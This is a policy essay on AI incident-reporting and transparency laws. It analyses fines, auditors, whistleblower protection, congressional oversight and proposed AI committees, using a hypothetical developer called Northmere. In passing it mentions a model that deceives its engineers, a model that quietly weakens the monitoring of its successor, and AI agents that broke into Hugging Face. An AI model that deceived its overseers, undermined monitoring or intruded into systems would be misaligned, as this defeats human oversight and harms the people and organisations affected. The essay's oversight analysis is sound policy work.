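If hiding a hazard is worth $50 million to a developer and the chance of detection is 20 percent, the penalty has to exceed $250 million to deter this. A gain of $50 million is plausible. A developer with revenue of $5 billion a year takes in that much in under four days, so avoiding even a short delay to a release could be worth $50 million.

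The legal penalties are much smaller. The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 discussion draft that led to the FRONTIER Act, would set a maximum fine of $1 million per violation and count each day as a separate violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The expected cost of a lie is $200,000 if it counts as a single one-day violation. If the violation continues until the false report is corrected, the maximum fines reach $250 million after 250 days. A company might argue that it made a false statement only once, on the day it filed, and the courts would have to decide.

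California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for later violations, and a $3 million fine with a 20 percent chance of detection has an expected cost of $600,000. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the federal draft may be more lenient than the state laws, which don't clearly cap a continuing violation at $1 million a day, so a state might punish several violations on the same day. That seems right for a company that breaks many rules at once, but the federal fine could be far larger for a single lie left uncorrected for a year. The EU's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue.

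Even these comparisons overstate the deterrent, because a company caught lying pays only if someone takes it to court. If the authorities pursue half of the lies they detect, the penalty needed to deter lying doubles to $500 million. The FRONTIER Act's fines match the draft's, but it would let both the federal Attorney General and any state attorney general who has opted in to receive reports sue. A state could then act if an administration were reluctant to sue a company it favoured, although a federal lawsuit would pause the state's. In Illinois, only the state's Attorney General can sue.

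The US House of Representatives text also sets a lower fine for a false report than for breaking an emergency order. A company that breaks an order faces up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who breaks one wilfully faces up to ten years in prison. A company whose false report keeps the Secretary of Commerce from issuing the order faces a tenth of that fine. It would make more sense to punish a lie about an imminent danger at least as severely as defiance of an order.

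Daily fines work much better against lateness. The recipient knows at once that a quarterly report is missing, so the chance of detection is close to 100 percent and $1 million a day should outweigh most reasons for delay. A late incident report is harder to detect because the recipient doesn't know about the incident. If Northmere withheld one for 30 days while it closed a deal, the maximum fine would be $30 million, and with a 20 percent chance of detection the expected fine would be at most $6 million.

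Damage to reputation adds to all these penalties, and for a well-known company the loss of customers might exceed any fine. But customers can punish only lies that someone exposes. Raising the chance of detection is usually easier than persuading a legislature to pass a $250 million fine, and most of the other remedies try to raise that chance.

### Auditors

The FRONTIER Act would require large AI developers to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verifier, licensed by the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards were good enough.

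The verifier would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, which would make it harder for the company to bargain over the findings. The company would then have 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to give a signed opinion on whether the fixes are adequate. If the verifier later learned that a company statement to the government was misleading, it would have seven days to report that. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to check the findings.

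The audit duty in Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, begins on 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that this leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. The law, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the company to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it, so any legislator can read at least those two documents.

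The Illinois audit is stronger in one respect than the annual audit in the federal FRONTIER Act, whose auditor would check only whether the company complied with its own framework. The Illinois auditor checks compliance with a whole section of the law, which includes the quarterly summaries about internal use and a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor's job therefore includes checking whether the company's reports are true. But incident reports are in a different section, so the auditor need not check whether the company reported every incident.

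A well-known weakness of auditing is that the company chooses and pays the auditor. Both texts forbid either party to have a financial interest in the other, and forbid payment that depends on the audit's result. But the company can still decide whether to rehire the auditor based on that result. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, expects a race to the bottom under the Illinois law, with auditors competing to cause their customers the least trouble. He thinks the problem is that a state government lacks the capacity to supervise such a specialised industry, not that the law is badly drafted. He thinks a federal agency with the power to license auditors and write detailed rules could do better.

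Licensing auditors would help, but the developer would still choose among the licence-holders. A better arrangement would be for the agency to assign auditors and pay them from a common fund. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a similar arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, in a randomised trial published in 2013. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and sometimes double-checked their work. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met its pollution limit. Pollution is easier to measure than catastrophic risk, but auditors of factories and of AI developers have much the same incentives.

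The FRONTIER Act would instead require the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This should discourage rubber-stamping, but a cautious verifier might list every conceivable defect, which would make the serious ones hard to find. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Injured people and victims' families would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without this immunity, few firms might accept the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But the immunity also removes one of their reasons to be careful. Victims could still sue the developer that hired the verifier. Bullock thinks the uncertain threat of such lawsuits is the only thing that would discourage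 companies from hiring rubber-stamp auditors under the Illinois law.

Verifiers also apply a loose standard, under which safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If that is read literally, a model with expected benefits of $20 billion could pass despite a 1 percent chance of a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is only $10 billion. Honest verifiers could easily disagree about the expected benefits or the expected loss. A legislator should give more weight to a verifier's factual findings, such as whether the company ran the tests it said it ran, than to its overall verdict.

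The consequences of a bad verdict are also unclear. Bullock complained that under the June draft, a company could hire an auditor, open its records and then perhaps do nothing meaningful about the recommendations. The FRONTIER Act improves on this by making the company explain itself and recording the verifier's opinion of the explanation. But its list of punishable violations doesn't include failure to carry out a recommendation. This is defensible for a regime built on reporting, since the point is to tell the government the truth, and a legislature that read of repeated refusals could change the law.

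Timing may also cause problems. Slow licensing would postpone the duty to hire a verifier, which begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for a client. The June draft would have required audits within a year of enactment and every six months after that, but DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the auditing section would have expired after three years. That would have allowed about five audits per company, a small market for a firm deciding whether to train specialists.

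The FRONTIER Act would require GAO to report every year to two congressional committees on whether verifiers are really independent of the AI industry, which would give Congress some direct warning if the system were failing. Companies, by contrast, worry that auditors will be too intrusive. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes industry criticism of the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and its data-sharing requirements.

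### Signatures and false statements

After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison. An AI law could likewise require a named executive to certify that each report is accurate and leaves out nothing important. Under the FRONTIER Act and the Illinois law, the auditors sign their reports, but no executive of the developer has to certify anything.

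Requiring an executive to sign a report works mainly by making the executive ask questions before signing. But an executive can still honestly claim not to have known that the report was false. Richard Scrushy, the head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Several of his finance chiefs pleaded guilty to fraud, but he said they had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. An AI law could reduce this problem by requiring executives to describe the checks they relied on when signing.

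The FRONTIER Act forbids a developer to knowingly make an inaccurate statement, or convey a false impression, in the transparency report it publishes when it releases a model. The ban doesn't cover incident reports or the confidential summaries about internal use. A general federal statute fills much of this gap by making it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly and wilfully lie to the executive branch about something material. The statute also covers documents that a law requires someone to submit to Congress, so a developer that lied in a required filing to a committee could face the same penalty.

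The Illinois General Assembly went further in some ways by banning any materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes it. The state doesn't have to show that the company knew the statement was false. But the law's main fines apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a smaller frontier developer that lied would break the law without being fined under that provision. Both texts excuse statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

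These rules do little to prevent empty reports. Northmere's first draft about its model's hacking ability called its safeguards "robust" and the remaining risk "acceptable", and a prosecutor could hardly prove either word false. A law that punishes false statements but allows vague ones may make reports vaguer, because a company's lawyers will see every number as a claim that might turn out to be wrong.

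### Whistleblowers

Employees know about many lies that an auditor would miss. Suppose 30 people at Northmere know that a report is false, and each has a 2 percent chance of telling the authorities. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one tells is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45 percent. Combined with the earlier 20 percent chance of detection by other means, the total chance of detection is about 56 percent. The penalty needed to deter a lie worth $50 million then falls from $250 million to about $89 million.

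Each of those people risks a very well-paid job, so the law has to reduce what they stand to lose by speaking. The June draft protected employees and independent contractors from retaliation. A worker who lost her job would be entitled to reinstatement, twice her lost pay plus interest, compensation for other losses and her legal costs, according to Rep. Trahan's office. An engineer on $400,000 a year who was out of work for 18 months would receive $1.2 million in back pay before interest.

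But the draft protected only people who reported a violation of federal AI law. Bullock calls this a serious defect, because a company could create a grave danger without breaking any law, and because state laws, including California's, already protect people who report violations. He prefers Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would also protect people who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety or national security. His objection is especially strong where companies have few duties apart from reporting. If Northmere may lawfully train a dangerous model, an employee frightened by it may have no violation to report.

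Bullock wrote that Trahan's office seemed open to fixing this, but the FRONTIER Act, introduced weeks later, has no whistleblower section. An engineer could use its confidential channel for incident reports, which is open to the public, but nothing in the bill would stop Northmere from firing her afterwards. Obernolte also sponsors the House version of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, according to DLA Piper, so Congress could add the protection separately. It should, because this is probably the cheapest way to raise the chance of detection.

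In Illinois, developers may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, or use contracts to prevent such reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee monthly on any investigation, and share complaints every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the complaint accuses.

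The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher qualifies, but an accountant who notices that the company has understated its computing bill probably doesn't. The list of protected recipients includes the state's emergency agency, the Attorney General and federal authorities, but not the state legislature. An engineer who took her concerns to a committee chair in Springfield would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which the new law leaves in place. When a reporting regime is meant to inform legislators, it should also protect employees who go to them directly.

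These state protections would probably survive the FRONTIER Act, because a ban on firing whistleblowers doesn't clearly fall under any kind of state rule the Act would block. But employees could no longer report breaches of state duties that the Act had displaced, so the protection for reporting dangers would matter more.

### Records that someone else keeps

A company finds it harder to lie when someone else has records of what it did. Suppose Northmere reports that its ninety-day run used 0.9 × 10^26 operations, just under the threshold. Its cloud provider's bills show 50,000 chips in use for the whole period. At full speed, those chips could have performed about 3.9 × 10^26 operations, so if the report is true, they ran at 23 percent of their capacity. If Northmere's earlier runs reached 40 percent, an official has good reason to ask for the logs.

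Chip sales, electricity bills and access records can support the same sort of check. Logs can also show when engineers first noticed a problem, and so whether the incident report was late. No current proposal sets up routine comparisons of this kind, although the FRONTIER Act's verifiers could ask for the company's records.

These checks are good at catching hidden training runs but weak on almost everything else. A cloud bill doesn't show whether the chips were training a new model or serving customers, let alone whether the finished model deceives its developer. A company that owns its data centres also keeps most of the records itself.

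### Templates and tests that nobody ran

The main advantage of a fixed template is that an official can easily spot an empty box on a form but might overlook a missing topic in a 60-page document. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which, without a template to fill in, complies with California's law by publishing a bare framework that describes its safety practices in general terms. Under the June draft, the Secretary of Commerce could have set minimum quality standards by rule, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, but lets her choose whether to prescribe a format for the reports.

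A template helps only if it requires the right information. The June draft included a pilot project for documenting AI models, with entries for the model's name, release date, supported languages and terms of service, among other things. A company could fill in all of these without revealing anything about the model's dangers. Templates also go out of date, and companies learn which answers avoid further questions. Changing a few questions each year would help with both problems, and keeping the rest would let readers compare answers from year to year.

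The most useful box would require the company to list the standard tests it did not run and explain why. This follows from Dye's argument. If a company can stay silent about a test, readers can't tell whether it has a bad result or none. If it has to tick either "run" or "not run", it can hide a bad result only by lying, and a single email or computing log could expose the lie. The FRONTIER Act and the Illinois law both call for the assessments that a company conducted under its framework, but neither expressly covers the ones it skipped.

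A company could avoid running a test so that it can truthfully tick "not run". It might also try the dangerous task informally and decide that this didn't count as a test. The law can address informal testing by defining a test as any attempt to measure the ability in question. Deliberate ignorance is harder to stop, but if a company spent $1 billion on training and skipped a test that costs $1 million, readers can reasonably suspect that it feared the result. An agency could also require every company to run a short list of tests.

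### Whether penalties make companies less candid

Some people would object that these rules will make companies say less. If an engineer's frank note about a failed safeguard can become evidence in a $1 million lawsuit, lawyers will tell engineers not to write such notes. The company may also stop looking for problems that it would have to report. On this view, legislatures would learn more of the truth under a gentler regime with no fines.

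The objection is partly right, and it is strongest against penalties for the problem itself. If Northmere would be fined for having a faulty safeguard, reporting the fault would expose it to the fine, so it will delay and soften the report as much as it can. The objection is much weaker against penalties for concealment, which Northmere can avoid by reporting honestly.

The law can protect companies that report early and in good faith, and reserve heavy penalties for those that hide information. American aviation has done something similar since the 1970s. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, unless the report reveals a crime or an accident. Moran's bill follows the same idea by limiting how a report can be used against the company that filed it.

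This works because it lowers the penalty that the deterrence condition requires. Suppose an honest report would cost Northmere $50 million, of which $40 million is fines and lawsuits over the fault it reveals. If the law removes that $40 million for companies that report on time, Northmere gains only $10 million by concealing the fault. At a 20 percent chance of detection, the penalty needed to deter concealment falls from just over $250 million to just over $50 million. A single $1 million fine is still far too small, but daily fines of that amount would exceed $50 million in under two months.

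The protection needs limits, or companies will abuse it. Northmere might file a vague report about every model, hoping to be forgiven for any fault found later. It might also report a fault, receive protection and then not fix it. Protection should cover only the facts the company disclosed, and only if it disclosed them before it knew that an auditor or employee was about to. It should also lapse if the company doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, and it shouldn't stop injured people from suing.

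## What legislators can do with a report they cannot veto

Suppose Northmere reports, honestly and on time, that its new model has deceived its engineers, and most members of a congressional committee want the company to stop using the model. The committee can't order the company to stop. Congress would also struggle to write a law giving itself that power, because of the Supreme Court's ruling in INS v. Chadha.

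### The veto that Congress lost

Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya, stayed in the United States after his visa expired. Officials acting for the Attorney General suspended his deportation, but the law let either chamber of Congress reverse such a decision by a simple vote, known as a legislative veto. In December 1975 the House reversed the suspensions for Chadha and five other people without debate.

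Chadha won in the Supreme Court in 1983 by seven votes to two. According to Mahoney, the Court in *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Chadha* treated the House's vote as lawmaking, which requires both chambers to agree and gives the president a chance to veto. The Court reasoned that the vote changed the legal rights of people outside Congress. A House vote to block Northmere's model would change Northmere's legal rights too. Justice Lewis Powell, who agreed with the result, thought the House had acted like a court by deciding one person's case without a court's safeguards. The same objection could be made to a vote on one company's model.

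Congress could still pass an ordinary statute against a single model. The Constitution forbids Congress from punishing a named person or company without a trial, but courts may uphold a law meant to prevent harm. In 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, and a federal appeals court rejected the company's claim that the law was an unconstitutional punishment.

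Laws that require a report followed by a waiting period also survive *Chadha*, because Congress can stop the activity during that period only by passing a new statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* discusses such laws alongside plain reporting duties and fast-track procedures for voting on an objection.

Arms exports show how much influence a waiting period gives legislators. The president must usually notify Congress 30 days before a large sale. Congress can pass a resolution against the sale, but the president can veto it, and Congress has never blocked a sale this way. In 2019 both chambers passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. President Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override him. Notice has still given legislators some influence, because administrations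 consult senior committee members beforehand and have sometimes delayed a sale when those members objected.

Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. After the November elections, Democrats hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. If every member voted, they would need votes from up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. If Northmere gave thirty days' notice of a training run, Congress would have time to hold a hearing but almost certainly not to pass a law that the president opposed.

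Congress has kept writing legislative vetoes into statutes since 1983, and agencies often comply because the same committees influence their budgets. This kind of informal bargain might influence the Department of Commerce, but Northmere doesn't depend on Congress for its budget.

### How parliaments differ

In Britain, many ministerial regulations lapse if either House of Parliament votes against them within 40 days. The House of Commons last rejected one in 1979. In Australia, either chamber can also cancel many such regulations, and the Senate, which the government often doesn't control, sometimes does.

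The European Parliament has a veto under the AI Act. The Commission can change the training compute threshold above which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, but either the Parliament or the Council can block the change within three months, which they can extend by another three.

These vetoes apply to general rules, not to individual models. The British Parliament could pass an Act giving itself a vote on each model, and no court could strike the Act down. But the governing party usually controls the Commons, so the Commons would rarely reject a model that ministers had accepted. More practically, British ministers sit in Parliament and have to answer questions there. Parliamentary committees can also hold hearings on AI, as one in Australia did in October 2026.

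### The powers that remain

Members of Congress can respond to an alarming report in several ways, but a company can most easily ignore the ones that take the least effort.

| Power | Who controls it | How fast it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and letters | Any member | Days to send, often weeks for an answer | The company can refuse |
| Pressure on agencies | Any member, though chairs have more influence | Days or weeks | The agency may disagree or lack the power to act |
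| Hearings | The committee's chair | Weeks | Invited witnesses can decline or say little |
| Subpoenas | The chair or a committee majority | Weeks, or more than a year if the company resists | A court may have to enforce them |
| Budgets | Both chambers and the president | Usually once a year | The money goes to agencies, not developers |
| New statutes | Both chambers and the president | Usually months or years | The president can veto them |

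**Questions and letters.** Four senators, two from each party, asked AI companies by letter to publish more information about safety, according to Senator Britt's office. The companies had no duty to answer. A letter carries more weight when its sender can follow it with stronger action. In September 2026, Senator Hawley wrote to Altman that a Senate subcommittee he chaired was investigating how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Senator Blumenthal sent his own questions, according to the Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

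**Pressure on agencies.** In August 2026, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its "unpredictable oversight" of frontier models and the standards it used to judge their risks (Office of Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Such pressure works best when the agency already has a power it could use. If the FRONTIER Act became law, a senator worried about Northmere could urge the Secretary of Commerce to issue an emergency order, and could publicly blame the Secretary for refusing.

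**Hearings.** The New York Times reported on 29 October 2026 that American intelligence officials suspected a woman close to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, of working for China. Five weeks later, on 3 December, Huang answered questions at a public Senate hearing. Congress usually takes longer, and it moved this quickly only because of a national scandal.

The House also questioned Huang in private that week, but the Republican majority excluded the Intelligence Committee (Solender and Curi, 2026, *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out of Jensen Huang briefing*). Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that its regular intelligence briefings made it uniquely able to ask how Nvidia's chips had reached China. Members with the right information can't use it at a hearing if the majority excludes them. A reporting law could therefore give the senior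 minority member of each receiving committee a right to question the company about its report.

**Subpoenas** can force a company to produce documents, but not always quickly. In October 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed Backpage, a classified-advertising website, for records of how it screened ads for sex trafficking. Backpage refused, and the Senate voted 96–0 to take it to court. A judge ordered it to comply in August 2016, and the subcommittee published its findings the following January. Northmere could train several models in that time. A reporting duty would let investigators ask for the logs behind a particular test result, which is harder for a company to resist than a demand for everything about safety.

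Congress could use the budget to pay the Commerce Department to hire more AI specialists, or to bar agencies from buying a model whose developer had not fixed a reported fault. But it can't count on an administration to spend the money as instructed. Zoe Lofgren, who is likely to chair the House Science Committee from January, accuses agencies of withholding funds for their own projects and wants laws that are "more prescriptive on how money is spent," according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*.

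**New statutes** are the strongest response and usually the slowest. The TikTok law shows about how fast Congress can pass a contested technology bill. Representatives introduced it on 5 March 2024, and President Biden signed a version of it fifty days later, on 24 April. Under Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, ten members of Congress would hear of Northmere's incident of 10 July 2027 by 19 July. If Congress then moved as fast as it did on TikTok, a law would follow on 7 September. Even a signed statute depends on the executive branch to enforce it. President Trump later told the Justice Department not to enforce the TikTok law while he looked for a buyer.

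The majority also decides which bills get a vote. In September 2026, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Action, not vacation*), but they could not force him to.

Congress can use a report to change the rules for the next model, but it will rarely act fast enough to stop the one the report describes. If legislators want someone to act within days, they have to give an agency or a court the power to do so before an emergency.

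### The committee that had to know everything

Congress created its strongest right to information for nuclear energy. In 1946 it put the atomic programme under a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, to oversee it. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of all its activities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, the committee used this right vigorously, and its demands for information arguably have no equivalent today.

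The committee also had powers that made its questions hard for the commission to ignore. Unlike other joint committees, it could send bills to both chambers, and it handled almost all legislation on atomic energy. From the 1960s, the commission's whole budget needed the committee's authorisation. The committee knew the commission's work in detail, while other members of Congress couldn't see much of the secret information and so had little basis for disagreeing with the committee.

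This arrangement had serious drawbacks. By the 1970s critics thought the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was promoting nuclear power instead of questioning it, and no rival committee had the knowledge to challenge the committee. According to a White House file at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, many members of Congress felt poorly informed about nuclear weapons. In 1974 Congress passed a law requiring the Joint Committee, which already had a right to be informed, to report to members every year.

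Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977 and divided its work among other committees, but the US Code's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* provisions still require the Secretary of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to keep the relevant committees "fully and currently informed". Those committees have the same legal right to information, but none has the Joint Committee's influence. This suggests that most of its influence came from controlling laws and funding, and from handling the subject for both chambers in one committee.

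The precedent also doesn't fit AI perfectly. The Atomic Energy Commission was a government agency that owned the country's nuclear material, whereas private companies own the leading AI models. A new AI committee with all the old committee's powers would have strong influence over Commerce but much less over Northmere.

### Covert action and the choice of timing

The intelligence committees' right to information is closer to an AI reporting duty, because they learn of activities they can't veto. The Congressional Research Service (2008) notes that people have often cited the atomic energy committee as a model for a joint intelligence committee, but each chamber still has its own. The president must tell both committees about covert actions (secret operations meant to influence events abroad), normally before they begin. In the most sensitive cases he may tell only eight people: the party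 leaders in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. When one party controls both chambers, four of these eight belong to the minority party, compared with two of the ten recipients in Moran's bill.

The law expressly says that the president doesn't need the committees' approval. If they object, they can argue with him in private or try to cut off the money later. In 1984 Congress cut off money for the Contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. That spring senators had been furious to learn that the CIA was helping to mine Nicaragua's harbours. The agency had told the Senate committee, but in a single sentence of a long briefing, and several members missed it.

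The Iran-Contra affair exposed a worse weakness. In January 1986 President Ronald Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and instructed the CIA not to tell Congress. The law allowed a president to skip advance notice if he informed the committees afterwards "in a timely fashion". The committees had still received no notice nearly ten months later, when a Lebanese magazine revealed the sales in November. Officials had also sent some of the proceeds to the Contras, despite the ban on funding them. In December the Justice Department argued that the law gave the president "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to tell Congress.

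In 1988 the Senate passed a bill requiring notice within 48 hours of the start of a covert operation, but it never became law. Congress tightened the rules in 1991 by requiring presidents to approve covert actions in writing and forbidding retroactive approval, but it kept the "timely fashion" wording on notice.

Moran's bill also sets a 48-hour deadline, but Commerce would have to meet it only for an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. If Northmere's incident embarrassed the administration, officials could decide that the danger had passed. Under a better rule, the deadline would run from when Commerce received any incident report, however serious officials thought the incident was. Commerce could add its own assessment later.

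### Inspections and alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways for Congress to supervise agencies. It can act like police on patrol, routinely checking a sample of agencies' work whether or not anyone has complained. Or it can set up fire alarms, giving citizens and interest groups the information and legal rights they need to object when an agency harms them. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress reasonably prefers alarms, because patrols take up a lot of time on agencies that have done nothing wrong, while someone who pulls an alarm brings legislators a real problem and will thank them for solving it.

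Periodic reports on AI help legislators patrol for problems. A committee can compare Northmere's quarterly summaries, notice that human experts are reviewing less of its models' work, and ask why before anything goes wrong. Incident reports serve as alarms. In McCubbins and Schwartz's theory, the people who raise the alarm want Congress to act, but an AI reporting law requires the company that may have caused the problem to raise it. If the law protects them, whistleblowers and independent verifiers are better suited to the job because they have less to lose from an investigation.

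Alarms are also less reliable when nobody outside the company can see the harm. Customers wrongly rejected by a bank's software can complain to their representative, but no customer would notice if Northmere's model quietly weakened the monitoring of its successor. Internal use of AI therefore needs more patrols than McCubbins and Schwartz's argument suggests. But their theory also predicts that legislators will neglect the periodic reports, because few voters reward a politician for reading a quarterly summary that lists no problems.

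### Who would read the reports

Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on technology, and the office produced about 750 studies on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. In 1995 a new Republican majority under Speaker Newt Gingrich closed it to save about $22 million a year, and cut the House's committee staff by a third. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Max Moran (2026) argues for rebuilding the office. GAO, Congress's auditor, set up a science and technology team in 2019 that does some of the same work, but legislators still have few specialists who could tell a good safety test from a bad one.

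Legislators already require more reports than they can use. The Washington Post found in 2014 that Congress was expecting more than 4,000 reports that year, on subjects as minor as trade in dog and cat fur. Congress passed a law in 1995 to end hundreds of reporting requirements, which suggests it didn't expect to need those reports. Some required reports don't arrive. Since 1986 the law has required the president to send Congress a national security strategy every year, but George W. Bush and Barack Obama each sent two in eight years.

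Legislators may leave a report unread even when they are deciding whether to go to war. Before Congress voted in October 2002 to authorise the invasion of Iraq, the intelligence agencies sent it a long classified assessment of Iraq's weapons. Congressional aides later told The Washington Post that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond the five-page summary. The full text contained important doubts about the evidence for a nuclear programme.

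AI reports should be easier to manage because so few companies would file them. Suppose five very large developers each sent Congress four internal-use summaries, two verifiers' reports and three transparency reports a year. Reading these 45 documents carefully, at 20 hours each, would take 900 hours, about half of one analyst's working year. Even if this estimate were four times too low, two analysts could do the work. It would be harder to find two people who can judge the reports and will take a government salary when Northmere would pay them several times as much. Congress would also need a right to see the documents, because the FRONTIER Act would send most of them to Commerce instead.

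*Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Dave Min's office, describes a House discussion in April 2026 at which lawmakers raised topics ranging from fake pornography to the war in Iran. Representative Maxwell Frost said he didn't trust Congress to set sensible limits. His worry is reasonable, and it strengthens the case for hiring a few experts before the first reports arrive.

### Proposals for a new committee

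Several senators think Congress needs a committee devoted to AI. Ben Ray Luján called for a Senate select committee, one set up for a particular subject, to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Ruben Gallego wrote to the leaders of both parties to request one after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic with a public warning about self-improving AI (Office of Ruben Gallego, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). John Hickenlooper proposed in November that the committee have "power and resources" and complement the existing ones, but he did not specify which powers (Hickenlooper, 2026).

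Chris Van Hollen, who was challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate Democrats, preferred a joint committee of both chambers. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a similar committee to address the danger of AI systems that automate AI research. But Van Hollen's committee would not take over other committees' legislative work, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid*. It would therefore lack one of the main powers that made the atomic energy committee strong.

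A committee that can't send bills to the floor can still influence legislation. The House's select committee on China has no legislative authority, but its leaders wrote the TikTok bill, and the Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 50–0 two days after they introduced it. The same approach could work for AI if the established committees cooperated.

Legislators may not agree to create a dedicated AI committee. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted details first, and Bernie Sanders did not immediately endorse the idea. In the House, some incoming chairs were lobbying against an AI panel to protect their own authority, according to a Semafor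 report relayed by Lau and colleagues. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined in October to rule one out.

The chairs have an obvious interest in keeping their power, but they can also fairly argue that AI affects banking, defence, medicine and schools, and that a single committee could not know all of these well. Catastrophic risks from frontier models are a narrower subject, with perhaps five large companies to follow. A small joint committee could receive the companies' reports and employ the specialists, while the existing committees kept control of their bills. The joint committee would lack much of the atomic energy committee's strength, but it would avoid most of the fight over jurisdiction and leave other committees free to disagree.

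Schumer defeated Van Hollen on 1 December and had not said whether he supported a new committee. Three days later lawmakers still hadn't decided, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Zoë Baird (2026) proposes that Congress create a bipartisan commission of officials and outsiders, citing the 9/11 Commission as a precedent. The 9/11 Commission took about twenty months to report, and Congress reorganised the intelligence agencies within five months of the report. But Congress didn't adopt the commission's proposal for a stronger intelligence committee, possibly modelled on the atomic energy committee. An AI commission could design a reporting system, but it would close before most of the reports arrived.

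Any new body will also have to decide how much to do in public. In 2023 Schumer held nine closed-door forums on AI with technology executives and others. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) object in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that the Senate never released a full record and that the resulting report was mostly about funding. They think the secrecy helps explain why the AI bills of that period failed. Republican opposition and a crowded calendar probably mattered as much, but voters can't press for a law against a danger they haven't heard of. A committee that received confidential reports could question the company in private about its security flaws, then hold a public hearing on what the law should require.

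### The Congress that meets in January

Some members of Congress have organised without waiting for a committee. In November 2026 Representatives George Whitesides, Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members from both parties. According to Lau and colleagues, the caucus plans to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, using its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community to find out what happened and advise Congress.

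A caucus is an informal group without subpoena power, so a company can decline to talk to it. It also wouldn't receive incident notices under Moran's own bill. The caucus could still explain a report to other members faster than a committee could schedule a hearing. Moran could help by amending his bill to let the ten recipients share notices with named members who have agreed to protect them.

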